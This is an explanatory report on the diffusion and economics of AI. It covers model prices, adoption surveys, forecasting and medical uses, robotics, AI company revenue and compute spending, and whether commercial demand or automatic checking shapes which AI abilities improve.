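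For the spread of applications, Roodman and Bye's figure matters more, since a company that only needs last year's ability can switch to the cheapest model that has it. A company that always buys the best model may see no saving. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a business pays for, but could not establish that it had fallen, and the data were too thin to test Roodman and Bye's estimate. Neither study covers the cost of retries, checking and having an employee approve the result, as a reader pointed out under Roodman and Bye's summary. Another reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

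### How many people and businesses use it

The availability of cheap, capable models doesn't show how widely they are used. Official surveys of adoption give very different figures, mainly because they count different things.

The longest frequently updated series on business use of AI comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", which added uses such as drafting emails, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. Because the question changed, the jump is not evidence that adoption grew. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence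 or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how easily the Bureau's figures can mislead. In September 2025, an investment firm published a chart of them in which use by large companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, use by large companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

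The eleven months between the two changes allow a rough test of whether adoption accelerated. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page tabulating the Census results, puts AI use at 17.3% of all employers in mid-November 2025, 19.8% twenty-two weeks later and 23.8% after another twenty-two weeks. The share rose by 2.5 points (14%) in the first period and 4.0 points (20%) in the second, so adoption sped up in both absolute and relative terms. The evidence is weak, because a single survey can differ from the one before by more than a point. The second rewording seems to have had little effect, as the figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%.

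Official figures from Europe are also rising quickly. *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, reports that the share of enterprises using AI rose by 11 percentage points in a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points. The latest EU-wide figure in Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) is for 2025. Two other studies draw on different respondents. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares business surveys with a survey of individuals.

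| Source | Who is counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses | 20% |
| Kent Applied, early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | 24.6% |
| Willison, October 2026 | US businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% |
| Destatis, 2026 | German businesses with at least 10 employees | 37% |
| Statistics Finland, spring 2026 | Finnish enterprises | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
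| Allen, November 2025 | People in the US using generative AI for work | 41% |

Much of the variation in estimates of AI use comes from firm size, because most businesses are tiny but most employees work for larger ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that weighting firms by number of employees raised the share to 32%. Business surveys presumably also miss some employees who use chatbots without the respondent's knowledge.

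Individuals took up generative AI faster than businesses did. Within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 39.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 had used it. That is nearly double the share that used a personal computer three years after its introduction, according to a survey cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). The comparison slightly favors chatbots, because a computer cost thousands of dollars while a chatbot was free to anyone who already had a phone. Near-daily use of AI had also more than doubled, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026.

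Scientists have adopted scalable methods in all 20 fields that Eamon Duede and colleagues examined in *Oil & Water? Diffusion of AI Within and Across Scientific Fields* (2024). They searched about 80 million papers and found that publications engaging with AI increased about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022. Their count includes older methods and papers that discuss AI without using it, so it overstates the use of neural networks. It also ends just as chatbots became widely available.

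### What users have gained

Businesses have so far noticed few gains from adopting AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Similarly, in Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses reported no effect on their total employment, about the same as two years earlier. But AI could improve work without changing headcount, and executives would find it hard to notice a gain of one or two percent.

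Weather forecasting offers clearer evidence, because forecasters check each forecast against what the storm did. Conventional models start from current atmospheric readings and calculate how the weather will develop. Google DeepMind instead trained a neural network on historical data about how storms behaved. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025.

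In its first real-time test, Hurricane Erin, the model did best at 72 hours or less, but officials plan evacuations three to five days ahead (Fortune, 2025). By the end of that season it was already one of the best models for both the path and the strength of storms, a hurricane researcher says in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. New models usually take years of refinement to get that far. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade.

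Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, in the 2026 season up to early September, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Before Hurricane Isaias made landfall in early October, conventional models first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. The season's average errors are good evidence of the model's accuracy, though one storm proves little. Human forecasters still make the final decision, according to the headline of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how many lives or how much property the extra day of warning has saved.

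The hurricane model is a specialized network trained on specialized data, much like the systems of 2012. It worked because meteorologists had spent decades collecting the records. So the methods still spread through specialized networks, as they did in 2012, as well as through newer chatbots.

The results in medicine are more mixed. Doctors use image-recognition software during colonoscopies to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues cite a randomized trial in ordinary practice that found no improvement in detection. They also describe a 2025 study of experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced such software. In colonoscopies done without the software, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward, which suggests that their own skills had declined. But the study had only nineteen doctors, and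 the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection.

Science may be a similar case. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference does not measure the tools' effect. The narrowing could be because neural networks work best on questions that already have plenty of data.

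### Where the spread has been slow

The same shortage of data helps explain why robots have fallen behind. They succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. People had already put billions of texts and photographs online, and developers could collect them cheaply. There was no comparable collection of the forces and joint movements involved in tasks such as emptying a dishwasher. A robot that attempted one task a minute, day and night, would produce about 525,000 examples in a year, while ImageNet had 14 million images before AlexNet was trained. Developers can generate attempts much faster in simulation, but the simulator has to model friction, soft materials and clutter accurately, or the robot learns movements that fail in a real kitchen.

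Robots also need to be more reliable than coding agents, because a programmer can discard bad code and ask for another attempt, but a robot can't undo breaking a plate. On METR's measure, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are roughly a quarter as long as those it completes half the time, and many physical jobs require much better than 80% reliability. Each additional robot also costs money to build, while copying software costs almost nothing.

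The business surveys show a similar divide between office work and physical work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of US businesses in the information sector used AI in May 2026, compared with around 14% in retail. Within health care, nursing and residential homes used AI about half as often as doctors' offices and other outpatient services, according to Kent Applied. Some of this divide may be due more to small firms having nobody to set up AI than to the models' limits. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of businesses using AI rose among those with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

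### Is machine learning a general-purpose technology?

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, told Parloff that "AI is the new electricity". Economists have a stricter version of this idea, the general purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it in *General purpose technologies* (1995) by three properties: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples.

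The traditional test uses patents. Economists look at the later patents that cite an invention and calculate how widely they are distributed across technical fields:

generality = 1 − Σ *s*²

Here *s* is the share of citations from each field. Generality is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 0.9 if they come equally from ten. But citations take years to build up, so the test identifies a general-purpose technology long after most businesses have had to decide whether to invest in it.

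In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?* (2023), Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements to seek an earlier answer. Employers advertise for skills as soon as they need them, so a technology with many uses should appear early in the advertisements of many industries. They compared a set of emerging technologies and found that machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was relatively likely to be general-purpose. Their method ranks technologies against one another and does not set a threshold for being general-purpose.

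The newer evidence supports their answer on two of the three properties. The methods keep improving, and Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century up to 1973. Use has also reached every sector that the surveys cover, though only a quarter of US businesses use the methods, far fewer than use electricity.

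It is much less certain that machine learning makes other industries more innovative. The hurricane forecasts are a good example, but a few examples do not establish a general pattern, and the executives' reports of no effect on productivity are evidence against one. Economic historians would reply that a lack of early gains is normal. Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little from electricity for decades because owners first used electric motors to drive machinery laid out for steam. Productivity rose in the 1920s, after they redesigned the buildings and the work around the new motors.

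This defence would apply equally well to a disappointing technology. A forecast with a date is more useful, and Yotzov and colleagues collected one from executives who had seen almost no effect so far. These executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, so repeating the survey in 2029 could show whether it did.

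## Does commercial money speed up progress?

Few businesses that use AI have noticed a gain in productivity, but they pay for it anyway, and AI companies spend much of that money on building better models. The case that commerce speeds up progress rests on a loop:

1. A company releases a better model, and customers spend more on it.
2. The extra revenue persuades investors and lenders to put in more money.
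3. The company spends both kinds of money on compute and staff.
4. With more compute and staff, it builds a better model, and the loop starts again.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. It can stall at the first step, because a better model brings in more money only if it compares well with its rivals. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one string of text. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue there within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

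The old models worked as well as ever, and their prices rarely changed. The typical model still on sale after a year earned almost as much as before, because the market had grown about twelvefold. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but didn't fall for translation. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

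OpenAI had a similar experience in the autumn of 2026, when the release of GPT-6.2 brought in little new money, even though Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two top models on the ECI. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the model's disappointing debut, which *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports. Competition therefore gives companies a strong reason to keep investing, even when the next model will only help them keep their existing customers.

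The third step takes time. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a company whose revenue suddenly rises has to rent existing chips, often at a high price. Experienced researchers are even scarcer. A Microsoft research head told Parloff in 2016 of a "bloody war for talent", with the best people getting offers comparable to those of professional football players. According to the figures in *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, OpenAI's staff grew 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. Some of the money spent on staff must simply have raised the pay of people already in the field.

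### How much compute does the money buy?

Spending and compute are related by a simple formula:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has actually grown fivefold a year since 2020, at the top of its earlier four- to fivefold range.

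This match is less impressive than it looks. The chip figure covers only the years since 2023, and analysts generally estimate the cost of a training run from the compute it used, so the numbers are not independent. But by this formula, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If developers had kept their spending constant since 2020 and chips had improved by 49% every year, training compute would have grown about 11-fold in six years, compared with the actual growth of about 10,000-fold.

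Part of the extra spending paid for longer runs on the same chips. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. During a run that long, a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and catch up.

OpenAI's figures also fit the formula. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data-center capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. It rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, or roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times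 as much as in 2025. With the usual improvement in chips, this would pay for another fourfold increase.

Compute may not keep getting cheaper when many companies want chips at once. According to Todd, the price of renting an H100 had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026. Stewart cites an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. When rental prices rise, the compute of a company that rents chips grows more slowly than its spending.

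AI companies can also increase their compute by taking chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. OpenAI and Anthropic together still used only 15–20% of the total at the end of that year, so they had room to keep outgrowing the industry for a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and growth in that supply has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

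### Customers' money and investors' money

Anthropic published detailed accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table combines Nolan's figures with the compute spending reported by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. The first-quarter figures and the second-quarter compute figure are calculated from totals and growth rates.

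| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | – | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the third quarter, compute spending grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute bought under multi-year contracts. It also lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts.

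Growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year, while 47% would multiply it between four- and fivefold. Not counting Google, revenue at the frontier companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year from a small base while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Earlier in the year, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep up that pace once it could no longer grow by overtaking OpenAI. Its slowdown in the third quarter, to a rate much closer to OpenAI's old one, helps answer that question.

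One quarter's slowdown may not be a lasting trend, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again.

Anthropic's spending on compute shows how revenue can finance the next model. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and by its own estimate used less than a third of this to serve customers. Most of the rest went on research and development. Revenue over the same six months was about $16.4 billion, so the compute for serving customers cost less than a fifth of what they paid. OpenAI's split seems to have been similar. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on compute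 for customers. On these figures, a company that only sold access to finished models would look very profitable, at least until its rivals released better ones.

Until recently, though, customers paid for less than half of what the two companies spent. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Customers covered 38% of the costs and investors paid the rest. For Anthropic, Epoch AI cites "optimistic" internal projections from December 2025 of a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion for the year.

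The two companies have since diverged. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. Its customers now pay for most of its research. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter, so it still depends heavily on investors.

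Expectations matter even for Anthropic, because it has to reserve compute years in advance. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, covering that sum would take all of its revenue for 13 years. If revenue tripled and then stayed level, it would take a little over four years. The suppliers that build this capacity are therefore relying on customers Anthropic does not yet have.

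The large cloud companies rely on them too. Epoch AI estimated in May that total spending on AI chips and data centers was on course to reach an annual rate of almost $1 trillion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of roughly $118 billion in the autumn. The comparison is rough, since much of the capacity serves other companies and data centers last for years, but AI revenue clearly didn't pay for the construction. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle paid for much of it from their older businesses, such as advertising, office software and cloud services. In June, their capital spending was on track to overtake the money from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which would leave them dependent on savings or borrowing.

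"Commercial money" comes from at least three groups: people who pay for AI, people who pay the same companies for something else, such as advertising, and investors who expect AI to be profitable later. Only payments for AI show that customers already find it useful. Advertising profits and investors' money can buy just as many chips, but the decision to spend them on AI depends on what executives and investors believe about the future.

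### Do larger markets lead to more inventions?

Economists have a general reason to expect money to attract innovation. An invention costs about the same to develop whether a thousand people buy it or a billion. Suppose a project costs *F*, succeeds with probability *q* and, if it succeeds, earns a profit margin *m* on total sales of *M*. A company that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead if:

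*q* × *m* × *M* > *F*

A project that costs $100 million, has a 10% chance of success and would earn a 50% margin needs a market of more than $2 billion to be worth trying. If the market doubles, a project that costs twice as much, or has half the chance of success, becomes worth trying too. This applies especially to large AI models, because many tasks share the cost of pretraining.

The theory is hard to test because good inventions also create large markets. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), a study of the American drug industry, Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the population. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for young people's drugs shrank relative to the market for middle-aged people's drugs. Drug companies had not caused the baby boom, so any link between these changes and new drugs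 would have to come from the market's effect on invention.

Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential market for each category of drug from each age group's size, income and use of those drugs. They then compared changes in market size with the number of new drugs approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% larger market attracted roughly 4–6% more new drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues later found a much smaller effect in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015). They measured market size by expected worldwide revenue and estimated that a 1% larger market led to about 0.23% more new drugs.

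Both studies support the direction of the effect, but their estimates are too far apart to apply a number to AI. Acemoglu and Linn also compared categories of drugs. If a company moves its chemists from antibiotics to heart drugs, the number of heart drugs rises, but medicine as a whole may advance no faster. A large market for AI could similarly draw researchers and chips away from other work, including other kinds of AI research. AI has also had no equivalent of the baby boom, which changed demand for reasons that clearly had nothing to do with the technology.

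### Where five breakthroughs came from

The history of individual systems gives some idea of whether the money came before or after the progress. Five well-known cases can test whether breakthroughs need a lucrative market, though they can't show how often commerce leads to them.

Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They trained it for less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Parloff notes that such chips, which Nvidia first designed for video games, had already helped to revive neural networks. The training images came from a free database run by another academic, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Commercial money had funded the chips' development, but it came from gamers, who were not paying for better image recognition.

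In this case, the AI industry's money followed the result. Google hired Hinton and both students, and its competitors recruited other leaders in the field. AI startups completed 121 funding rounds in the second quarter of 2016, up from 21 in the same quarter of 2011. They raised more than $7.5 billion over those five years, more than $6 billion of it after the start of 2014.

The Transformer fits the claim much better. A team mostly at Google published it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on translation, already a Google product. But the team trained its larger translation model in three and a half days on eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. Google's money mattered because it paid a group of skilled researchers to work on the problem. The attention mechanism at the center of the design came from academic work, a 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau,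 Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. Google published the design openly, which let OpenAI build its GPT models on it.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for the researchers and the many chips behind AlphaGo, though hardly anyone would pay for a machine that plays Go. Google presumably hoped that the methods would be useful elsewhere, and it also gained a great deal of publicity. AlphaGo is evidence that a rich company will pay for research without an obvious product, but it counts against the narrower idea that progress comes from applying machine learning to lucrative problems.

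OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donors, and it released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-2 in early 2019 with no product to sell. Donations were enough to develop these two models, which showed that pretraining on large amounts of text worked and that a larger model worked better. But to continue, OpenAI needed more compute than its donors were paying for. In March 2019 it set up a company that could offer investors a limited return, saying it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing. Microsoft, betting on future revenue, invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI depended on that investment to build GPT-3, which was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and was released in 2020.

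OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". Commerce had already contributed a little, since OpenAI had developed the training method partly on requests that paying customers had sent to its earlier models. The main effect of commerce came after the release. ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, Epoch AI notes. Of the five cases, only this one set off the whole loop, from a popular product to revenue, investment and much larger models.

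The Transformer and ChatGPT therefore fit the claim, AlphaGo fits only the part about company money, and AlexNet and the early GPT models don't fit it, except through the market for video games. Each first version cost far less than the systems developers later built on it. Commercial money seems to have mattered more for scaling up ideas that already worked than for finding them.

Revenue from language models also can't explain all of the growth in training compute, which was already about fivefold a year in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when no company earned much from these models. Investors and the profits of older businesses paid for that growth, and customers have since begun to pay part of the cost. Revenue grew faster in 2025 and early 2026, but Epoch AI still fits a single trend of fivefold annual growth in compute to the whole period. It has little data on closed models after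 early 2025, so it could have missed a recent change. On the available figures, commercial money has kept compute growing at a rate that would otherwise have become unaffordable, but has not made it grow any faster.

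## Does commercial demand decide which abilities improve?

A company that buys more compute still has to decide what to train its models to do. If demand from paying customers guides that choice, the abilities they pay for should improve faster than other abilities. Companies' published research gives some idea of their priorities. A more direct test is to compare AI's progress on work that has a large market with its progress on work that has a small one.

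### What companies publish

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether AI research was becoming less varied and whether companies had a narrower focus than universities. They downloaded the abstracts of 1.84 million papers from arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, and identified the AI papers by their vocabulary. They then used an algorithm to group words that tended to occur together into topics. After discarding groups of stock academic phrases, they had more than 550 topics, such as medical imaging, advertising and legal questions.

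They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly the papers spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity depends only on how different the topics are, where two topics count as far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two different topics, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Three equally common topics at a distance of 1 from one another have a diversity of 0.67. If one topic grows to 80% of the papers and the others shrink to 10% each, diversity falls to 0.34. If the shares stay equal but the distance between two of the topics drops to 0.2, diversity falls to 0.49.

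Balance and the Rao-Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, then stagnated from 2017 until the data ended in August 2020. Weitzman diversity changed more smoothly and at different times. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used another topic algorithm, selected papers differently, or used the same number of papers from each year. A few of these tests showed a decline at the end, but "stagnation" describes most of the results better than the "narrowing" in the paper's title.

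The timing makes it harder to blame companies for the stagnation in the diversity of AI research. Their share of the research almost doubled over the decade, but diversity rose during the first half. It stopped rising in the year Google's researchers published the Transformer. When one method works well on many problems, researchers have a reason to drop the alternatives, whoever employs them.

Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author covered a less diverse range of topics on every measure. They compared random samples of 1,000 papers, because a larger collection would tend to cover more topics. The company papers concentrated on language, images, recommendations, advertising and the computing infrastructure for deep learning, and less often covered health, ethics and other kinds of AI. Papers without a company author covered self-driving cars more often, even though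 companies had invested heavily in them. Some companies may have kept that work secret.

The contrast is weaker between individual organizations. Klinger and colleagues estimated the effect of being a company in 18 ways, allowing for how much each organization published. Only five estimates differ clearly from zero, although all five are negative. The organizations with the narrowest focus included Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. These universities may have adopted the priorities of the companies they work closely with, or both groups may have pursued whatever looked most promising.

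Company papers also received about twice as many citations, averaging 26.5 compared with 13.6. The gap remained about twofold after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. They suggest that companies could steer the field this way, but call their analysis descriptive and leave the causal question open. Some of the extra citations may come from other companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports that industry researchers favor citing industry papers more strongly than academics favor citing academic ones. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also describes papers funded by large technology companies as more insular. The citation gap therefore probably overstates how much companies influence universities.

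### Compute, hiring and fashion

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, came closer to measuring a cause. AlexNet's victory in 2012 surprised most computer scientists and suddenly made graphics chips important for AI research but not for most other computer science. Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 conferences to estimate how much each type of organization would have published at AI conferences without this shock. They based the estimate on conferences in other parts of computer science.

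| Type of organization | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split partly to a "compute divide". Before 2012, most researchers used similar general-purpose chips and competed mainly on ideas. Hardware later became a large part of the cost. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million to train, while the world's largest university robotics laboratory had an annual budget of $90 million.

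Elite universities gained almost as much as the companies did, even though they had no AI products to sell. This suggests that compute and skilled staff determined who could take part, but it is weak evidence about whether customers determined what participants studied. The text of the papers is better evidence on that question, since the large companies published more on deep learning than either group of universities.

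Hiring explains part of the companies' narrower focus. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced researchers' careers through their publications and found a growing net flow from universities to companies. Deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were more likely to move. Many of them had therefore chosen a commercially useful subject before a company hired them, although the prospect of a well-paid job may have influenced the choice. The citations of researchers who moved rose at first relative to those of similar researchers who stayed in universities, but the advantage faded.

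Researchers gave mixed accounts. Work (2016) interviewed twelve people in universities and companies for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, some of whom had moved between the two. Many of those who had gone into industry said that their research had not fundamentally changed. One felt less pressure over the direction of their research there than at a university, where the next paper was always due. Another was returning to a university because their company had turned to outside clients and its research had become more short-term. The interviewees had recommended one another for the study, so their views may not be typical.

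An academic in the study complained about reviewers who wanted to reject papers without experiments on Atari games, old video games that DeepMind had made a popular test of AI. Hardly anyone would pay for a program that plays these games, but they give every attempt a score. If the academic was right, DeepMind had changed what other researchers worked on without any demand from customers.

Much of the field has since shifted to large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes an abrupt reordering of topics after 2022 at all five AI conferences it covers. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the number of papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025, while work on many older, more specialized topics stopped growing.

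However, a shared writing style can make papers seem closer in subject than they are, which distorts measures of topic diversity. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent loss of diversity in the health and life sciences after 2022. After the analysts removed 105 stock phrases, the trend looked much closer to the flat trends in physics and mathematics. Klinger and colleagues also removed many such phrases, but fashionable words could still affect their results.

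Academic teams still do AI research very differently from companies, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), which studied about 9,000 AI papers with published code. Most of the papers had only academic authors. Teams that combined academic and company researchers chose questions and methods closer to those of companies, and had more success with both their papers and their code. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that such collaboration was less common than expected between 2021 and early 2025. It did not establish whether the two sectors' topics are drifting apart.

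Paper counts are also a poor guide to who builds the best systems. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that companies accounted for only about 22% of papers on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. But they produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to an AI Index figure cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies therefore have far more control over what leading models can do than their share of papers suggests. To find out whether demand guides how companies use that control, researchers have to look at the models' abilities rather than paper counts.

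### Market size or automatic checking?

According to the market explanation, abilities improve fastest where companies expect to earn the most. The rival explanation is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can mark right or wrong. Reinforcement learning needs a mark for every attempt, and automatic marking takes few resources.

In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, three people judge each piece of AI work, taking an average of 11.4 minutes each, or 34 minutes in all. At that rate, marking a million attempts would take 570,000 hours, a year's work for about 285 people. A computer can run a short set of software tests a million times for a tiny fraction of what that labor would cost.

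Both explanations predict fast progress in programming, so the more useful cases are those with only one of the two advantages.

| Kind of work | Market | Automatic checking | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Large | Often possible | Fast |
| Research mathematics | Small | Possible for formal proofs | AI solved famous open problems in 2026 |
| Freelance projects | Large | Usually difficult | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |
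| Slow, uncertain judgment | Sometimes large | Very difficult | Hard to measure |

Epoch AI has found especially fast progress in programming and mathematics. Programmers are demanding customers, as their quick switching between models on OpenRouter showed. Their work also comes with tests that can run automatically, although a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Either commercial demand or automatic testing could therefore explain the fast progress in programming, and the finding doesn't help us choose between them.

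### Mathematics without many customers

Few people would pay much for a new theorem. But mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in a formal language, and a program can then check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

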